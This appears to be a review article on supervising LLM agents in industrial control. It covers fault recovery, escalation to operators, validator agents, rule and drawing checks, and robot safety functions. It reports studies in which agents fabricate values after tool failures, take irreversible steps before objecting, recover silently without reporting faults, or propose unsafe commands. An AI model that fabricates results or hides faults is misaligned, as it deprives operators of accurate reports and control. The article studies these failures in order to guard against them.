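In all ten runs, the coordinator concluded that the clockwise path was unreliable and sent the plate counter-clockwise, which takes five steps to reach edge 1 instead of one. It needed between 26 and 71 tool calls to complete the order, compared with a minimum of 21.

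Köhle and colleagues say it succeeded because it could see the whole conveyor and had a narrower job, leaving assembly and inspection to the specialists. The single agent had to handle everything in one growing conversation and got stuck in long series of retries. The peers had to pass news of the fault from one agent to another. These explanations fit the results, but the researchers did not test them separately.

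The arrangement that handled the conveyor fault best was therefore the worst at handling defective blocks. A plant could choose confidently between the arrangements only if it knew which faults to expect, but the argument for using agents here is that nobody can list the faults in advance.

### What a supervisor would need to see

An ordinary trace of the conveyor fault would contain a series of move commands, each followed by a report of success, so a supervisor could not find the fault in it. To show the fault, the trace would also need the plate's measured position before and after each command. The single agent's program deletes old state records from the conversation to save space, so a plant would have to store them elsewhere.

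The supervisor would also need to know what the agent had concluded and what it was about to do. Here, the agent could usefully report that two attempts to move the plate clockwise from edge 0 had failed, that the belt was probably blocked there, and that it proposed to move the plate counterclockwise instead. An operator could check this by looking at the belt, and might also know something the agent doesn't, such as that a colleague is working on the far side of the conveyor.

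Successful recovery can also hide the fault. The solve rate counts fulfilled orders, so an agent that delivers the product without reporting the broken belt scores as well as one that reports it. The belt stays broken, and every later plate has to take the longer route. A plant would want the agent to raise a maintenance alarm even when it has found a way to continue.

Asking for approval each time would remove some of the benefit, particularly at night or when one operator looks after several lines. As a compromise, the plant could approve some recoveries in advance. It might let an agent send a plate the long way round a guarded conveyor, but require approval before the agent skips an inspection or uses a machine that nobody has set up for the product.

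### When the agent should stop and ask

Only one of the nine challenges involved a person. In that challenge, the agent had to call a refill tool when a magazine was empty and wait for an operator to confirm. All three arrangements did this in every run, but the need for help was obvious and the designers had provided a tool for requesting it. Hidden faults are harder because the agent first has to notice that something is wrong.

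Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected faults into the tools that six models used for simulated tasks such as booking travel and managing files, then measured how often the models noticed. They treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded. Models with a reasoning mode noticed fewer faults than their counterparts without one, though they changed their next action more often.

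Telling the agent to check every result made no difference in the one pair of models on which Kraishan tried it. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents asserted values they did not have, or invented reasons for withholding them, in 10 to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state for the agent to report cut this rate by a factor of about ten. Giving an agent a defined way to report failure may help more than telling it to be careful.

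Agents are also poor at deciding when to decline a task or ask for help. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), agents passed 75 to 89% of tasks when they had all the information, but 4 to 24% when they had to realise that something was missing and ask for it. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one that it should decline or query. The best model handled both correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents took an irreversible step before objecting, such as cancelling a flight and then finding that they could not rebook it. The equivalent in a factory might be emptying a tank before checking that the next one has room.

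These were office-style tasks, and newer models may do better. Still, it seems unwise to rely on the agent alone to decide when to stop, since ordinary software could handle some of those decisions. If a move command returns success but the plate hasn't moved, the software can flag the mismatch at once. After a second mismatch, it could block further attempts and call an operator. A limit on repeated failures would also have ended the coordinator's loop in challenge 7 long before it timed out.

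*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) tests a milder version of this idea. Its monitor checks each returned result against simple rules, such as that a price must be positive, and learns most of these rules from normal runs. If a result breaks a rule, the monitor sends the agent a warning and a list of tools that might help it recover. On a set of difficult tasks with injected faults, this raised the completion rate from 10.9% to 28.1%. A warning without the list had no measurable benefit, which suggests that a factory's warning should include options, such as calling the operator. In a test that went beyond the kinds of rule it had learned, the monitor caught only 46% of faults.

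### Agents that correct one another

Another approach is to have a second model check the first. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), 6 to 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended in a confident fabrication, and a monitoring model that checked the structured tool outputs reduced the rate. Javal Vyas and Mehmet Mercangöz of Imperial College London had already applied a similar idea to physical equipment in *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* (2025). Their framework normally runs without a person in the loop. An operator agent proposes an action, and a validator agent accepts or rejects it. If the validator rejects the action, a reprompting agent helps revise the proposal, which then goes back to the validator.

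Each model controlled a small laboratory heater for 40 minutes and had to switch it off above 27°C and on below 25°C. GPT-3.5 chose the right action at the first attempt in 60% of its 423 decisions. Correction raised this to 85%, which left 62 wrong. GPT-4o was right more than 99% of the time before correction.

The temperature was nevertheless outside the 25–27°C band for almost half of GPT-4o's run. GPT-4 was right 96% of the time after correction, but the temperature was outside the band for more than half of its run. Vyas and Mercangöz blame GPT-4's slow responses. It made a decision only about every 19 seconds, and each command stayed in effect until the next one. The heater also kept warming after it was switched off. GPT-4o responded much faster, so the switching rule was probably part of the problem. The validator checked whether each action followed the rule, so an action could pass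 while the temperature was still too high.

In a follow-up experiment in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) used two heaters and pointed a fan at one of them to imitate a fault. The agents had to keep the average temperature at a target. On the physical rig, GPT-3.5 missed the target by 1.03 degrees on average, compared with 0.76 for a PID controller, the standard formula-based method in industry. In simulation, its error was about three times that of the PID controller. According to the abstract, an ablation (a test with one component removed) showed that the reprompting loop was critical, but the paper gives no separate results for the ablation. The clearest evidence for the loop is GPT-3.5's improved accuracy in the first experiment.

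The models got some of the physics wrong. In one case the model gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter, and in another it ignored heat loss. One set of predictions was accurate to 0.1 degrees after 3 seconds but 3.3 degrees too high after 30. The temperature validator also had instructions to predict temperatures from the heater equations, so it could have made the same mistakes as the operator agent, which would make it a weaker safeguard than an independent check.

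Feedback did not always change a model's behaviour. In a separate planning test, the models had to find a route from a faulty state to normal operation on a diagram of permitted steps. The prompts told them to avoid routes they had already tried, but most retries repeated one of those routes. After a set number of failed attempts, the framework hands control to a conservative fallback or a human operator. The operator therefore takes over only after the agents have failed, and may have little time to understand the situation.

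The group's later work relies less on models to check models. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose recoveries for a simulated mixing plant and a simulated chemical reactor. The system tries each proposal in a digital twin, a simulation that mirrors the plant, and conventional software checks the result against fixed limits. When a cooling valve was stuck nearly closed, GPT-4.1-mini found an acceptable setting in all ten runs, usually after about two corrections. GPT-4o-mini found one in only four, and repeated feedback did not help in the others. The researchers conclude that this loop corrects occasional slips but not systematic errors in a model's reasoning.

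*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) also recommends a firmer division of authority, in which the language model is never allowed to execute an action. The system logs every proposal with the information behind it, the validator's verdict and the outcome. The researchers call this record "non-negotiable" for industrial use. They advise against using a language model where existing rules cover the faults or where the process needs a response within milliseconds.

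### From the simulation to a live line

The two-heater experiment gives some idea of what changes on real equipment. A decision took 34 seconds on average on the physical rig and 12 in the simulation. The simulation paused while the model worked, but the real heaters kept heating, so the readings no longer matched the model's predictions and it needed more corrections. The longest decision on the rig took 73 seconds, and a conveyor carrying other plates would keep moving during that time.

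In Köhle and colleagues' factory, the simulation always has the plate's true position. A real state tracker would have only what its sensors and controllers reported. If it updated the plate's position whenever the conveyor reported success, the record would repeat any error in that report, and the agents would have no mismatch to notice. The coordinator's ten recoveries therefore depend on position data that a real plant would need extra equipment to collect, such as a separate sensor at each edge.

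The hidden faults were also simpler than many real ones. The belt segment didn't move the plate at all, whereas a worn belt might move it on some attempts or leave it halfway between two edges. Retrying was harmless in the simulation, but pushing repeatedly against a jammed plate could damage a real conveyor. The heaters were real, but they were small and slow and couldn't hurt anyone.

Testing each recovery in a digital twin first does not fully solve this because, as Vyas and colleagues acknowledge, the twin can only check an action against faults that someone has already modelled. If the twin models the conveyor's belt as working, the blocked route will pass the test.

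Köhle and colleagues had not yet connected their agents to physical machines. They suggest that agents could instead write a production program and test it in the simulation, and an engineer could then review and approve it before it reaches the hardware. This would restore advance approval, but the finished program could not reroute production around a belt that failed later.

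## Checking an agent's proposals against the plant's drawings

The tool filter in Köhle and colleagues' simulated factory could take tools away from an agent, but it could not stop the agent from misusing the tools it kept. A stricter method is to check every proposed command against a description of the plant that the language model did not write. Chemical plants already have such a description in their engineering drawings. *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) presents a framework called Autonomous Action Execution, in which ordinary software compares a model's proposals with these drawings before any command reaches a valve.

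### Keeping the model in one layer

The framework has four layers. The language model works only in the Monitor layer, where it observes the plant and proposes actions but has no write access. Verification software decides whether a proposal is acceptable, and if it is, execution software carries it out. Schall also calls these programs agents, but they follow fixed rules and contain no language model.

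Other software collects the plant's current state, recent measurements, drawings and operating procedures, and turns them into a text document for the model. The model might use it to produce a diagnosis, for example that a reactor is overheating because too much material is flowing in.

Schall gives three reasons for keeping the model away from the controls: its output varies from run to run, it can make things up, and it has no built-in understanding of physics. Rule-based software returns the same result every time it receives the same proposal and plant data, so engineers can test it before use. A persuasive explanation from the model doesn't affect the drawing checks, because they examine the command itself.

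### The drawing as a graph

A piping and instrumentation diagram shows the vessels, pumps, valves and measuring instruments in a process plant, and the pipes and signal lines that connect them. Each device has a tag, such as FV-101, which usually identifies it in the control software as well.

Software can store this drawing as a graph in which each device is a node with properties such as its type, and each pipe or signal line is a link between nodes. Alimin, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) convert diagrams from a standard data format into such graphs so that people can ask a language model questions about them. Schall uses the graph to reject proposals. Because the links follow the flow, a program can start at a valve and trace everything the valve feeds.

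### One command, four checks

The following plant and its rules are fictional. Valve FV-101 lets raw material into a reactor, and pump P-102 moves liquid from the reactor to a distillation column. The reactor has triggered a high-temperature alarm. The model proposes narrowing FV-101 from 60% open to 30%, so that less material reacts.

The software first looks for the tag in the graph and finds it. If the model had named a nonexistent valve, such as FV-110, the proposal would fail this check.

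Next, the software checks that the control system can move the device. FV-101 has an actuator, so it passes. A hand-operated valve on the same pipe would fail, and so would a temperature sensor.

The software then checks the valve's fail state. Many valves have a spring that opens or closes them if they lose power or compressed air, and designers choose whichever position is safer. The feed valve of a reactor that can overheat would normally fail closed. A simple rule might forbid moving a valve away from its fail state while a related alarm is active. The command to move FV-101 from 60% to 30% open passes because it moves the valve towards closed, but opening the valve fully would break the rule.

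Finally, the software traces the pipes downstream to the reactor, the pump and the column. Running the pump almost dry would damage it, so the engineers require FV-101 to stay at least 20% open while P-102 is running. The command passes at 30% and would have failed at 10%. The drawing shows that the valve feeds the pump, but someone who knows the pump has to set the 20% minimum.

Schall adds a list of forbidden actions for each scenario, which can rule out commands that the drawing alone would allow.

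### Forty-three crafted proposals and fifty model runs

Schall tested the framework on five synthetic scenarios. Three come from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used as a benchmark since 1993. The other two, PolyReactor and Dryer, are the best and worst cases for the language model.

Schall wrote 43 proposals to test whether the validation software would miss any errors. It missed none in the categories it covers, which are the errors that the four drawing checks are designed to detect and the actions on the forbidden list. In another test, a language model ran 50 times and proposed unsafe actions in 10% to 70% of runs, depending on the scenario. The software again caught every invalid proposal in the covered categories.

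The 10% to 70% range is a good reason not to connect such a model directly to a valve, although 50 runs across five scenarios give only a rough estimate. The perfect detection rate is less informative, because a program that looks up tags in a list should catch every tag that is not on it. The result mainly confirms that the code applies its own rules correctly.

Rosenthal's software in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) detected 100% of unsafe proposals. But it blocked proposals using the same limits that defined "unsafe", so Rosenthal describes the figure as true by construction.

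A detection rate also does not reflect how many good proposals a check rejects. Software that rejected every proposal would score 100% too, but it would block any proposal to stop the reactor from overheating.

### Permitted, physically consistent and wrong

Suppose the cold raw material entering the fictional reactor is mainly what keeps its temperature down. Closing FV-101 could then make the reactor hotter. The command would still pass all four checks, because none of them predicts the temperature.

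*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) reports a similar mistake in a simulated acetone plant. A drum that collects liquid from the top of a distillation column was leaking. A controller keeps the drum's level steady by adjusting how much liquid flows out, and GPT-5 nano lowered the controller's target level. The controller existed in the plant and the model was allowed to change its target, but the change drained a drum that was already leaking. A protective interlock stopped the plant after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes when no agent intervened.

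When the system first tested proposals in a digital twin, it chose to cut production and reduce how much liquid the column drew from the drum. This kept the plant running until the simulated leak ended. Drawings don't show the drum's condition or its likely future level, both of which mattered here.

Vyas and Mercangöz compared five set-ups in 20 fault scenarios, 18 of which end in a plant stop without an agent. One set-up checked only that a command was well formed and within its permitted range. The other four added a digital twin, a set of rules, the rules plus a simulation, or a second call to the same language model as a judge.

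*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework with rules for checking an agent's proposals. With each proposal, the agent must submit a record that cites its evidence, names the hazard and lists the procedural steps it has completed. Software compares the record with a trusted log of measurements and checks that the agent has the authority to act. The proposal must pass every check, so strong evidence cannot make up for missing authority. Checking a proposal against these rules takes more account of the plant's current state than checking it against a drawing can.

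The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop in Vyas and Mercangöz's experiment.

| Model | Basic check only | Second model call | Digital twin | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

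In the top row, the agent could act every five minutes while a fault lasted. In the other rows, it acted once per fault, and again only after a new urgent alarm or pump failure. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops means little. The simulation also paused while the agents and checks worked, and it used an exact digital twin of the simulated plant, though no real plant has an exact twin.

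The rules made the largest difference for Llama, the smallest model, cutting its plant stops from 13 to 7. When GPT-5 nano could act repeatedly, the rules and the digital twin each cut its stops from 9 to 5. Rejecting bad commands may not fully explain Llama's improvement. In four scenarios with a single failed pump, Llama did nothing with only the basic check, but with the rules it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. A filter cannot produce an action the model never proposed, so the required record and the feedback on rejected proposals probably guided the model.

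The rules also let some bad proposals through. In a separate test, a program submitted a deliberately inadmissible proposal in each of the 20 scenarios, and the rules blocked 12, including attempts to bypass a protective function and requests for emergency measures without evidence. Vyas and Mercangöz warn against treating this as an estimate of the rules' general reliability, but it contrasts usefully with Schall's perfect score.

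In four scenarios where the plant lost cooling, Misra and colleagues found no single permitted action that would keep it within its limits. The right response in those scenarios is to call for help. They count "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid actions, so an agent can pass the checks by handing the problem to a person.

### Old drawings and badly set limits

If a technician replaces FV-101 with a valve that fails open and nobody updates the drawing, the fail-state check will still treat "closed" as the safe direction. If someone reroutes a pipe without updating the drawing, the software will trace the old route and may miss a pump that the valve now feeds.

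Drawings of simulated plants usually match the plant. Vyas and Mercangöz, for example, generated their diagram from the simulator's definitions and used software to confirm that the documented interlocks matched the working ones. In a real plant, people have to record each change to keep the drawings accurate.

For *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) worked with a real plant in Korea that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. They recorded their knowledge of it in a graph with 162 nodes, including facts that an ordinary drawing would not show. For example, one humidity sensor reads too high, and a status flag can indicate normal operation while the drying unit is cycling abnormally. Operators learn such facts from experience and have to write them down. Joo and Kim tested their agents on four past incidents. The plant's staff had added the lessons from only two of them to its knowledge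 files.

A missing rule is hard to notice because the software approves the command, but a badly set rule shows up when it blocks commands it shouldn't. In Rosenthal's simulation, DeepSeek-V4-Flash set purity targets for a distillation column every five minutes. Before accepting a target, the software simulated the next 30 minutes and checked nine limits. It blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, 534 of them because the column's normal purity target lay exactly on the upper safety limit, so the slightest overshoot counted as a violation.

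In 221 cases, the software rejected the normal target and then substituted that same target. Under one set of operating conditions, it ended all 50 runs at the first step because it had no earlier accepted target to use instead. The check was useful in 318 cases, where it replaced proposals that strayed from the normal target. But an operator who saw hundreds of pointless blocks might well start to ignore them or switch the check off.

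Checking proposals one at a time can also miss gradual drift. When the column drifted from its target, Rosenthal's agent sometimes accepted the new position as the target. Each small step passed the check, and the software intervened only when its forecast crossed a limit. These interventions reduced the worst accumulated error from 11.5 to 0.77 but did not return the column to its original target. When the agent later tried to return it, the software blocked the attempt because its simulation predicted an impossible flow.

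### Limits on a tool's arguments

A simpler check, which needs no drawing, tests the type and range of each value the agent sends. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026) applies this check to the tools that control an electron microscope. The stage that holds the sample may tilt between −80° and +80°, and an exposure may last from a thousandth of a second to 60 seconds. When told to tilt the stage to 95°, the agent sent that value. The server rejected the call before it reached the simulated microscope, and the agent reported the rejection and suggested a value within the range.

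They call this "bounded execution at the tool boundary, not safety". A tilt of 70° is within the range but could still be wrong for a particular sample or when another part of the microscope is in the way. They place the limits at the bottom of a four-layer model, below hardware interlocks, operator approval, and the facility's policies and permissions. They tested the limits only in software.

Some systems clip a value instead of rejecting it. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026) describes one such system for building ventilation and cautions that clipping guarantees neither comfort nor stable control. Clipping can also hide a mistake. If the microscope's server had changed 95° to 80° without reporting the change, the stage would have moved to an angle that nobody requested.

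Joo and Kim used a fuller set of limits on their real plant. Their software checks whether the agent may change the variable, whether the value is in range and whether a person has changed a setting recently. It also limits the size of each change and the total change over time, and enforces a wait between changes. If a command passes, the software writes the value and reads it back. It records every command, including those it refuses. With these checks in place, the agents brought the controlled variable into its target band in 12 of 14 live runs.

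The check for recent human changes is particularly useful for oversight because it keeps an agent from immediately undoing an operator's decision. A limit on the total change could also slow the kind of drift Rosenthal observed, and neither requires the software to understand the process.

### Fixed priorities between agents

Two commands can each be within limits and still conflict. In *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, Nogueira and Skogestad (2026) give each control loop in a dairy barn's ventilation system its own language-model agent. A fixed set of priorities settles any conflict, regardless of what the models produce.

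Selectors, which are functions that pass on the largest or smallest of several values, implement the priorities. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026) explains them with the example of a barn whose fan must keep carbon dioxide below 1,000 parts per million and the temperature above 5°C. A faster fan removes more carbon dioxide but also more heat. The carbon dioxide limit has the higher priority, so the last selector in the chain passes on the higher of the fan speeds it receives.

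On a cold night, the temperature agent might request a fan speed of 20% and the carbon dioxide agent 60%. The selector chooses 60% regardless of what the temperature agent argues, so the barn gets colder but the air stays breathable.

But the selector works only with the numbers it receives. If the carbon dioxide agent mistakenly requests 10%, the fan runs at 20% and the gas builds up, even though the rule has settled the conflict as designed. A plant would still need an independent carbon dioxide alarm, or a conventional controller that takes over when the level gets too high.

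Nogueira and Skogestad simulated four days of mixed-season weather, during which a small model running offline chose new settings every five minutes. Each decision came with a written reason for the logbook. They also tried Claude as the coordinator in place of the fixed rules, but only the rules can guarantee the same priorities every time.

### Architecture, and who writes the rules

Schall concludes that using language models safely in process plants depends fundamentally on the system's architecture. Even a model that proposes something unsafe in 70% of runs does no harm if independent software stops every unsafe proposal. Safety then depends much less on the model than on parts that engineers can inspect and test. Process engineers already follow this principle when they separate control from protection and add independent layers of defence. The checks can also stay in place when a vendor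 retires the model.

Some evidence suggests that giving a model better information is not enough to prevent bad proposals. Vyas and Mercangöz gave GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini more details about the process in scenarios where nano had failed, but the details did not consistently help. In several trials, both models kept proposing to draw more liquid from a drum that was already emptying. These are small models, and the strongest ones of late 2026 would probably do better, but plant staff cannot know in advance which mistakes their next model will make.

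A software check can refuse a bad command, but the original fault remains until someone proposes a good one. The model's instructions also matter. Rosenthal's drift occurred in six of ten runs, and the software check only contained it, while adding one line to the prompt eliminated it.

The main objection to Schall's conclusion is that safety then depends on whoever writes the rules. Someone has to list the forbidden actions, specify the pump's minimum flow and decide that carbon dioxide matters more than cold. If that person overlooks a case, the software will approve the same mistake every time. Misra and colleagues stress that people write these judgements and that others need to review them. A proposal that passes has satisfied one version of one plant's rules, which does not prove that the plant or the rules are safe.

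The rules also cannot cover everything the model might do. If they specified the right action for every situation, the plant would not need a language model. The model is most useful in situations the rules don't cover, where the checks also offer the least protection. An operator or a digital twin has to evaluate the commands that the rules allow.

The objection is right that the burden shifts to the engineers who write the rules, but the shift is often worthwhile. Engineers can write and review a rule without time pressure, while an operator may have seconds to spot an error in a proposed command. Each rule then applies to every later proposal. The plant would have to keep maintaining the system, updating its graph before returning a modified section to the agent's control and checking after every incident whether the existing rules would have stopped the command that caused it.

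## Robot cells: keeping the language model out of the safety function

A reactor usually heats up slowly enough for software to check a proposed valve setting before anyone is in danger. There is much less time with a robot arm, because a person walking towards it can cover three metres in two seconds, so the function that stops the arm can't wait for a language model. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write the stopping rule, but the resulting "safety agent" runs without one.

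### Separation distance and response time

A safeguard such as a light curtain must be far enough from the hazard that the machine stops before a person reaches it. Engineers have long calculated this distance as S = K × T + C, where K is the person's approach speed, T is the total time from detection to standstill, and C allows for how far a hand or arm can intrude before the safeguard detects it.

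The formula comes from ISO 13855. Its third edition, *Safety of machinery* (2024), replaced the 2010 version. The safety-equipment maker Pilz gives the current form, S = (K × T) + DDS + Z, in *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*. DDS is the new name for C, as Controls, Drives & Automation explains. Z is a margin for things like measurement error and weakening brakes. K is 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for a reaching hand or arm.

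A language model is too slow for the safety function, as a few example response times show. With K at 1.6 m/s and the allowances left out, a total time of 0.1 seconds requires 0.16 metres of distance. A 2-second model call requires 3.2 metres before the robot begins to brake. At 34 seconds, the average decision time on Vyas and Mercangöz's two-heater rig, the distance would be 54 metres.

Engineers who measure T also have to use the highest of ten measurements, not the average, according to Pilz. A hosted model's longest delay is hard to establish because its reply time depends on the network and on the load on the vendor's computers. Software could stop the robot whenever a reply took longer than two seconds, but the distance would then have to cover the full two seconds every time.

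### What the language model does

Huang and colleagues, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company SIMMIR Tech, use the language model only at the design stage. They give it a description of the workspace and ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, and tell it to answer as a senior functional safety expert. From its answer, ordinary software extracts the maximum speed at which person and robot approach each other, the signal delay, the robot's braking distance and the required diagnostic coverage, which is the share of dangerous faults that the system must detect by itself. The software then builds this rule:

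distance ≥ maximum speed × signal delay + 1.5 × braking distance

If the fault-detection requirement fails a check, the procedure stops without producing a rule. If it passes, engineers verify the rule before anyone uses it. Overseeing a language model is much easier here than when it sends commands, because a reviewer can spend a week checking a single line of mathematics.

The line needs that review because no standard gives the braking distance of a particular robot, so someone has to measure it. Huang and colleagues also don't report how often the model interprets the standard correctly.

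The distance this rule gives looks too short for many robots. The rule counts only sensing and computing time as signal delay and relies on the factor of 1.5 to cover braking. ISO 13855 includes braking time in the total stopping time, T, because the person keeps walking while the robot slows down.

Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s towards a person who is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. After a signal delay of 0.058 seconds, the robot brakes steadily and stops in 0.4 seconds, travelling 0.2 metres. The rule requires a separation of 0.45 metres, but the gap shrinks by 0.15 metres during the delay and 0.84 metres during braking, including 0.64 metres walked by the person. The total is 0.99 metres, so at the required separation the robot would hit the person before it stopped. The ISO formula for moving hazards, which adds a term for the robot's own travel, also gives 0.99 metres before allowances.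 With steady braking, the factor of 1.5 covers the person's steps only if the robot moves at 6.4 m/s or more.

An installer could set a larger stop zone, but the example shows how a plausible formula that a language model takes from a standard can end up in a safety system with an error only a specialist would notice.

### Two boards that monitor each other

While the robot is running, a small neural network marks the people in camera images. Fixed software converts each mark into a distance from the robot and assigns the person to a zone. The robot makes a controlled stop if anyone is in the stop zone, slows if anyone is in the warning zone, and otherwise runs at full speed.

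Two identical, inexpensive computer boards do this work in parallel. Each has its own memory, power supply and watchdog timer (a circuit that triggers a safe state if the software freezes). Either board can send a safety signal without waiting for the other. They exchange regular "heartbeat" messages, and each measures the other's voltage. If processing takes too long or the voltage becomes unstable, the software orders an emergency stop. It also discards old images so a backlog can't delay its response to a person who has just walked in.

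If one board fails, the other keeps protecting people while the first restarts. The aim is to meet Category 3 of ISO 13849, which requires that a single fault not disable the safety function.

This arrangement protects well against a broken board, but much less well against a mistake that both boards share. If the neural network doesn't recognise a person crouching behind a pallet, a second copy will probably miss them too. A different kind of sensor, such as a laser scanner, would be more likely to catch the error.

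### What the tests measured

Huang and colleagues timed 10,000 cycles in scenes with one worker in clear view, a partly hidden worker, or several workers. The average delay from camera to decision was 35 to 40 milliseconds, depending on the scene. The longest was 58 milliseconds, in which a person walks about 9 centimetres.

The researchers treat the longest delay they measured as the worst case, although 10,000 cycles of 35 milliseconds cover only about six minutes and a robot cell may run for years. The software's time limit therefore matters more than the measurement, because it triggers a stop when a cycle is unexpectedly slow.

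Huang and colleagues also injected four kinds of fault. The table shows their detection and recovery times, along with how far a person would walk at 1.6 m/s before detection.

| Fault | Time to detect | Distance walked | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-network processor hangs | 2 ms | 0.3 cm | 0.3 s |
| Supply voltage drops | 38 ms | 6 cm | 40 s |
| Heartbeat stops | 52 ms | 8 cm | 40 s |
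| Sensor fails | 2,010 ms | 3.2 m | 1.2 s |

The two-second wait before a sensor fault registers is meant to avoid false alarms, but a person can walk as far in that time as during a two-second model call. The second board covers this gap only if its own camera view still works. During a 40-second restart, the cell depends on one board, and the design relies on no second fault occurring in that time.

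The largest gap is that the researchers report how quickly the system decides but not how often its network fails to detect a person, and a fast decision is no use when that happens.

They do report accuracy for two experimental functions, which ran on a workstation instead of the boards. One looks for objects that don't belong in the workspace, and the other looks for dangerous behaviour, such as a sudden movement towards the robot. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the object detector averaged 0.68 and the behaviour detector 0.75. The object detector scored only 0.45 on one data set. Functions this unreliable could perhaps provide an extra warning, but they shouldn't decide that a robot may keep moving.

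Huang and colleagues don't claim full certification. They describe the work as a practical path towards it.

### What the robot standard requires

A thoroughly revised edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, appeared in February 2025. It rates how dependably safety functions work, using performance levels from a to e. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the default for an emergency stop is level c. The default is level d for a protective stop, which is triggered by a safeguard such as a light curtain or Huang and colleagues' camera, and for the function that holds a robot to its reduced speed of at most 250 millimetres per second. Designers can choose another level only after a more comprehensive risk assessment.

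The previous edition of ISO 10218 required performance level d and Category 3 in almost all cases, and Huang and colleagues chose these targets. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* describes alternatives in the new edition, one of which is a probability of dangerous failure below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That limit is equivalent to about one dangerous failure in 258 years of continuous operation.

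Nobody could demonstrate such a rate by testing alone, because showing it with 95% confidence would take about 770 years of operation without a dangerous failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of switches, relays and processors, and from how well the system detects its own faults. Software doesn't wear out, so functional-safety practice treats its faults as design errors. Developers specify exactly what the program must do, then review and test it against that specification.

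A language model fits neither method. It has no known rate of dangerous failure, and nobody has specified what it must output for every input. Most models also choose each word at random from a weighted set of options, so a model that ordered a stop in a thousand tests could do something else the next time it received the same input.

Developers can make the output much more repeatable by turning sampling off, but the model can still repeat a wrong answer. It can also give different answers in nearly the same situation, because two camera images or sets of sensor readings are almost never identical, and a small difference in the input can change the output.

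### Standards work on AI in safety functions

The ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), distinguishes three ways of combining AI with functional safety. AI can be part of a safety function, conventional safety functions can guard equipment that AI controls, or AI can help people design safety functions. Huang and colleagues combine the first and third, with a neural network inside the safety function and a language model in the design work. A language-model agent that moves a robot behind a conventional light curtain is an example of the second. This arrangement is the easiest to justify, because the evidence that the light curtain works doesn't depend on the agent.

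The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an identical national edition of the report, explains why machine learning inside the safety function is harder. It is difficult to explain why a learned function behaves as it does, or to guarantee its performance. The function may mishandle an important case that the training data left out. Training a model further after testing also moves it away from the behaviour that was tested, so even an improvement weakens the evidence for its safety.

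These difficulties also apply to Huang and colleagues' person detector. Its task is much narrower than a language model's, so engineers can at least define a missed detection and count how often one occurs.

Nemko Digital points out that TR 5469 offers guidance, not requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. The examples part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. Until the series is finished, a manufacturer that wants AI in a safety function has to build much of the safety argument itself.

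### Checking a robot's plan against the manual

Some robots operate machines by pressing buttons on a panel, as a person would. A light curtain can't stop such a robot from pressing the wrong button. MaCoPlanner, a system from August 2026, checks a robot's plan for operating an industrial panel against a formal version of the manual. This resembles checking commands against plant drawings, except that a manual contains mostly procedures, so the order of the steps matters.

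*Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (2026) explains how software can check that the steps of a plan are in the right order. Each rule becomes a finite-state automaton, a diagram of states and the events that lead from one to another. For example, a manual may require the operator to close the clamp before starting the spindle. The automaton for this rule begins in the state "clamp open". Closing the clamp moves it to a state in which starting the spindle is permitted, while starting the spindle too early moves it to a violation state. The software goes through the plan step by step and rejects it if any automaton reaches a violation state. The same method can stop two robots from using one machine at the same time.

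Someone still has to turn the manual into rules. In *Robot Operating Home Appliances by Reading User Manuals* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, builds a symbolic model of a household appliance from its manual. The system then matches the actions in that model to the buttons on the real control panel. This saves a lot of work, but if the system misreads the manual, it produces a wrong rule. As with Huang and colleagues' formula, an engineer should check the rules before a robot uses them.

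*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a 2026 analysis of robotic manipulation, describes systems that replace slow formal checks with a learned approximation. The approximation saves computing time but may make mistakes of its own.

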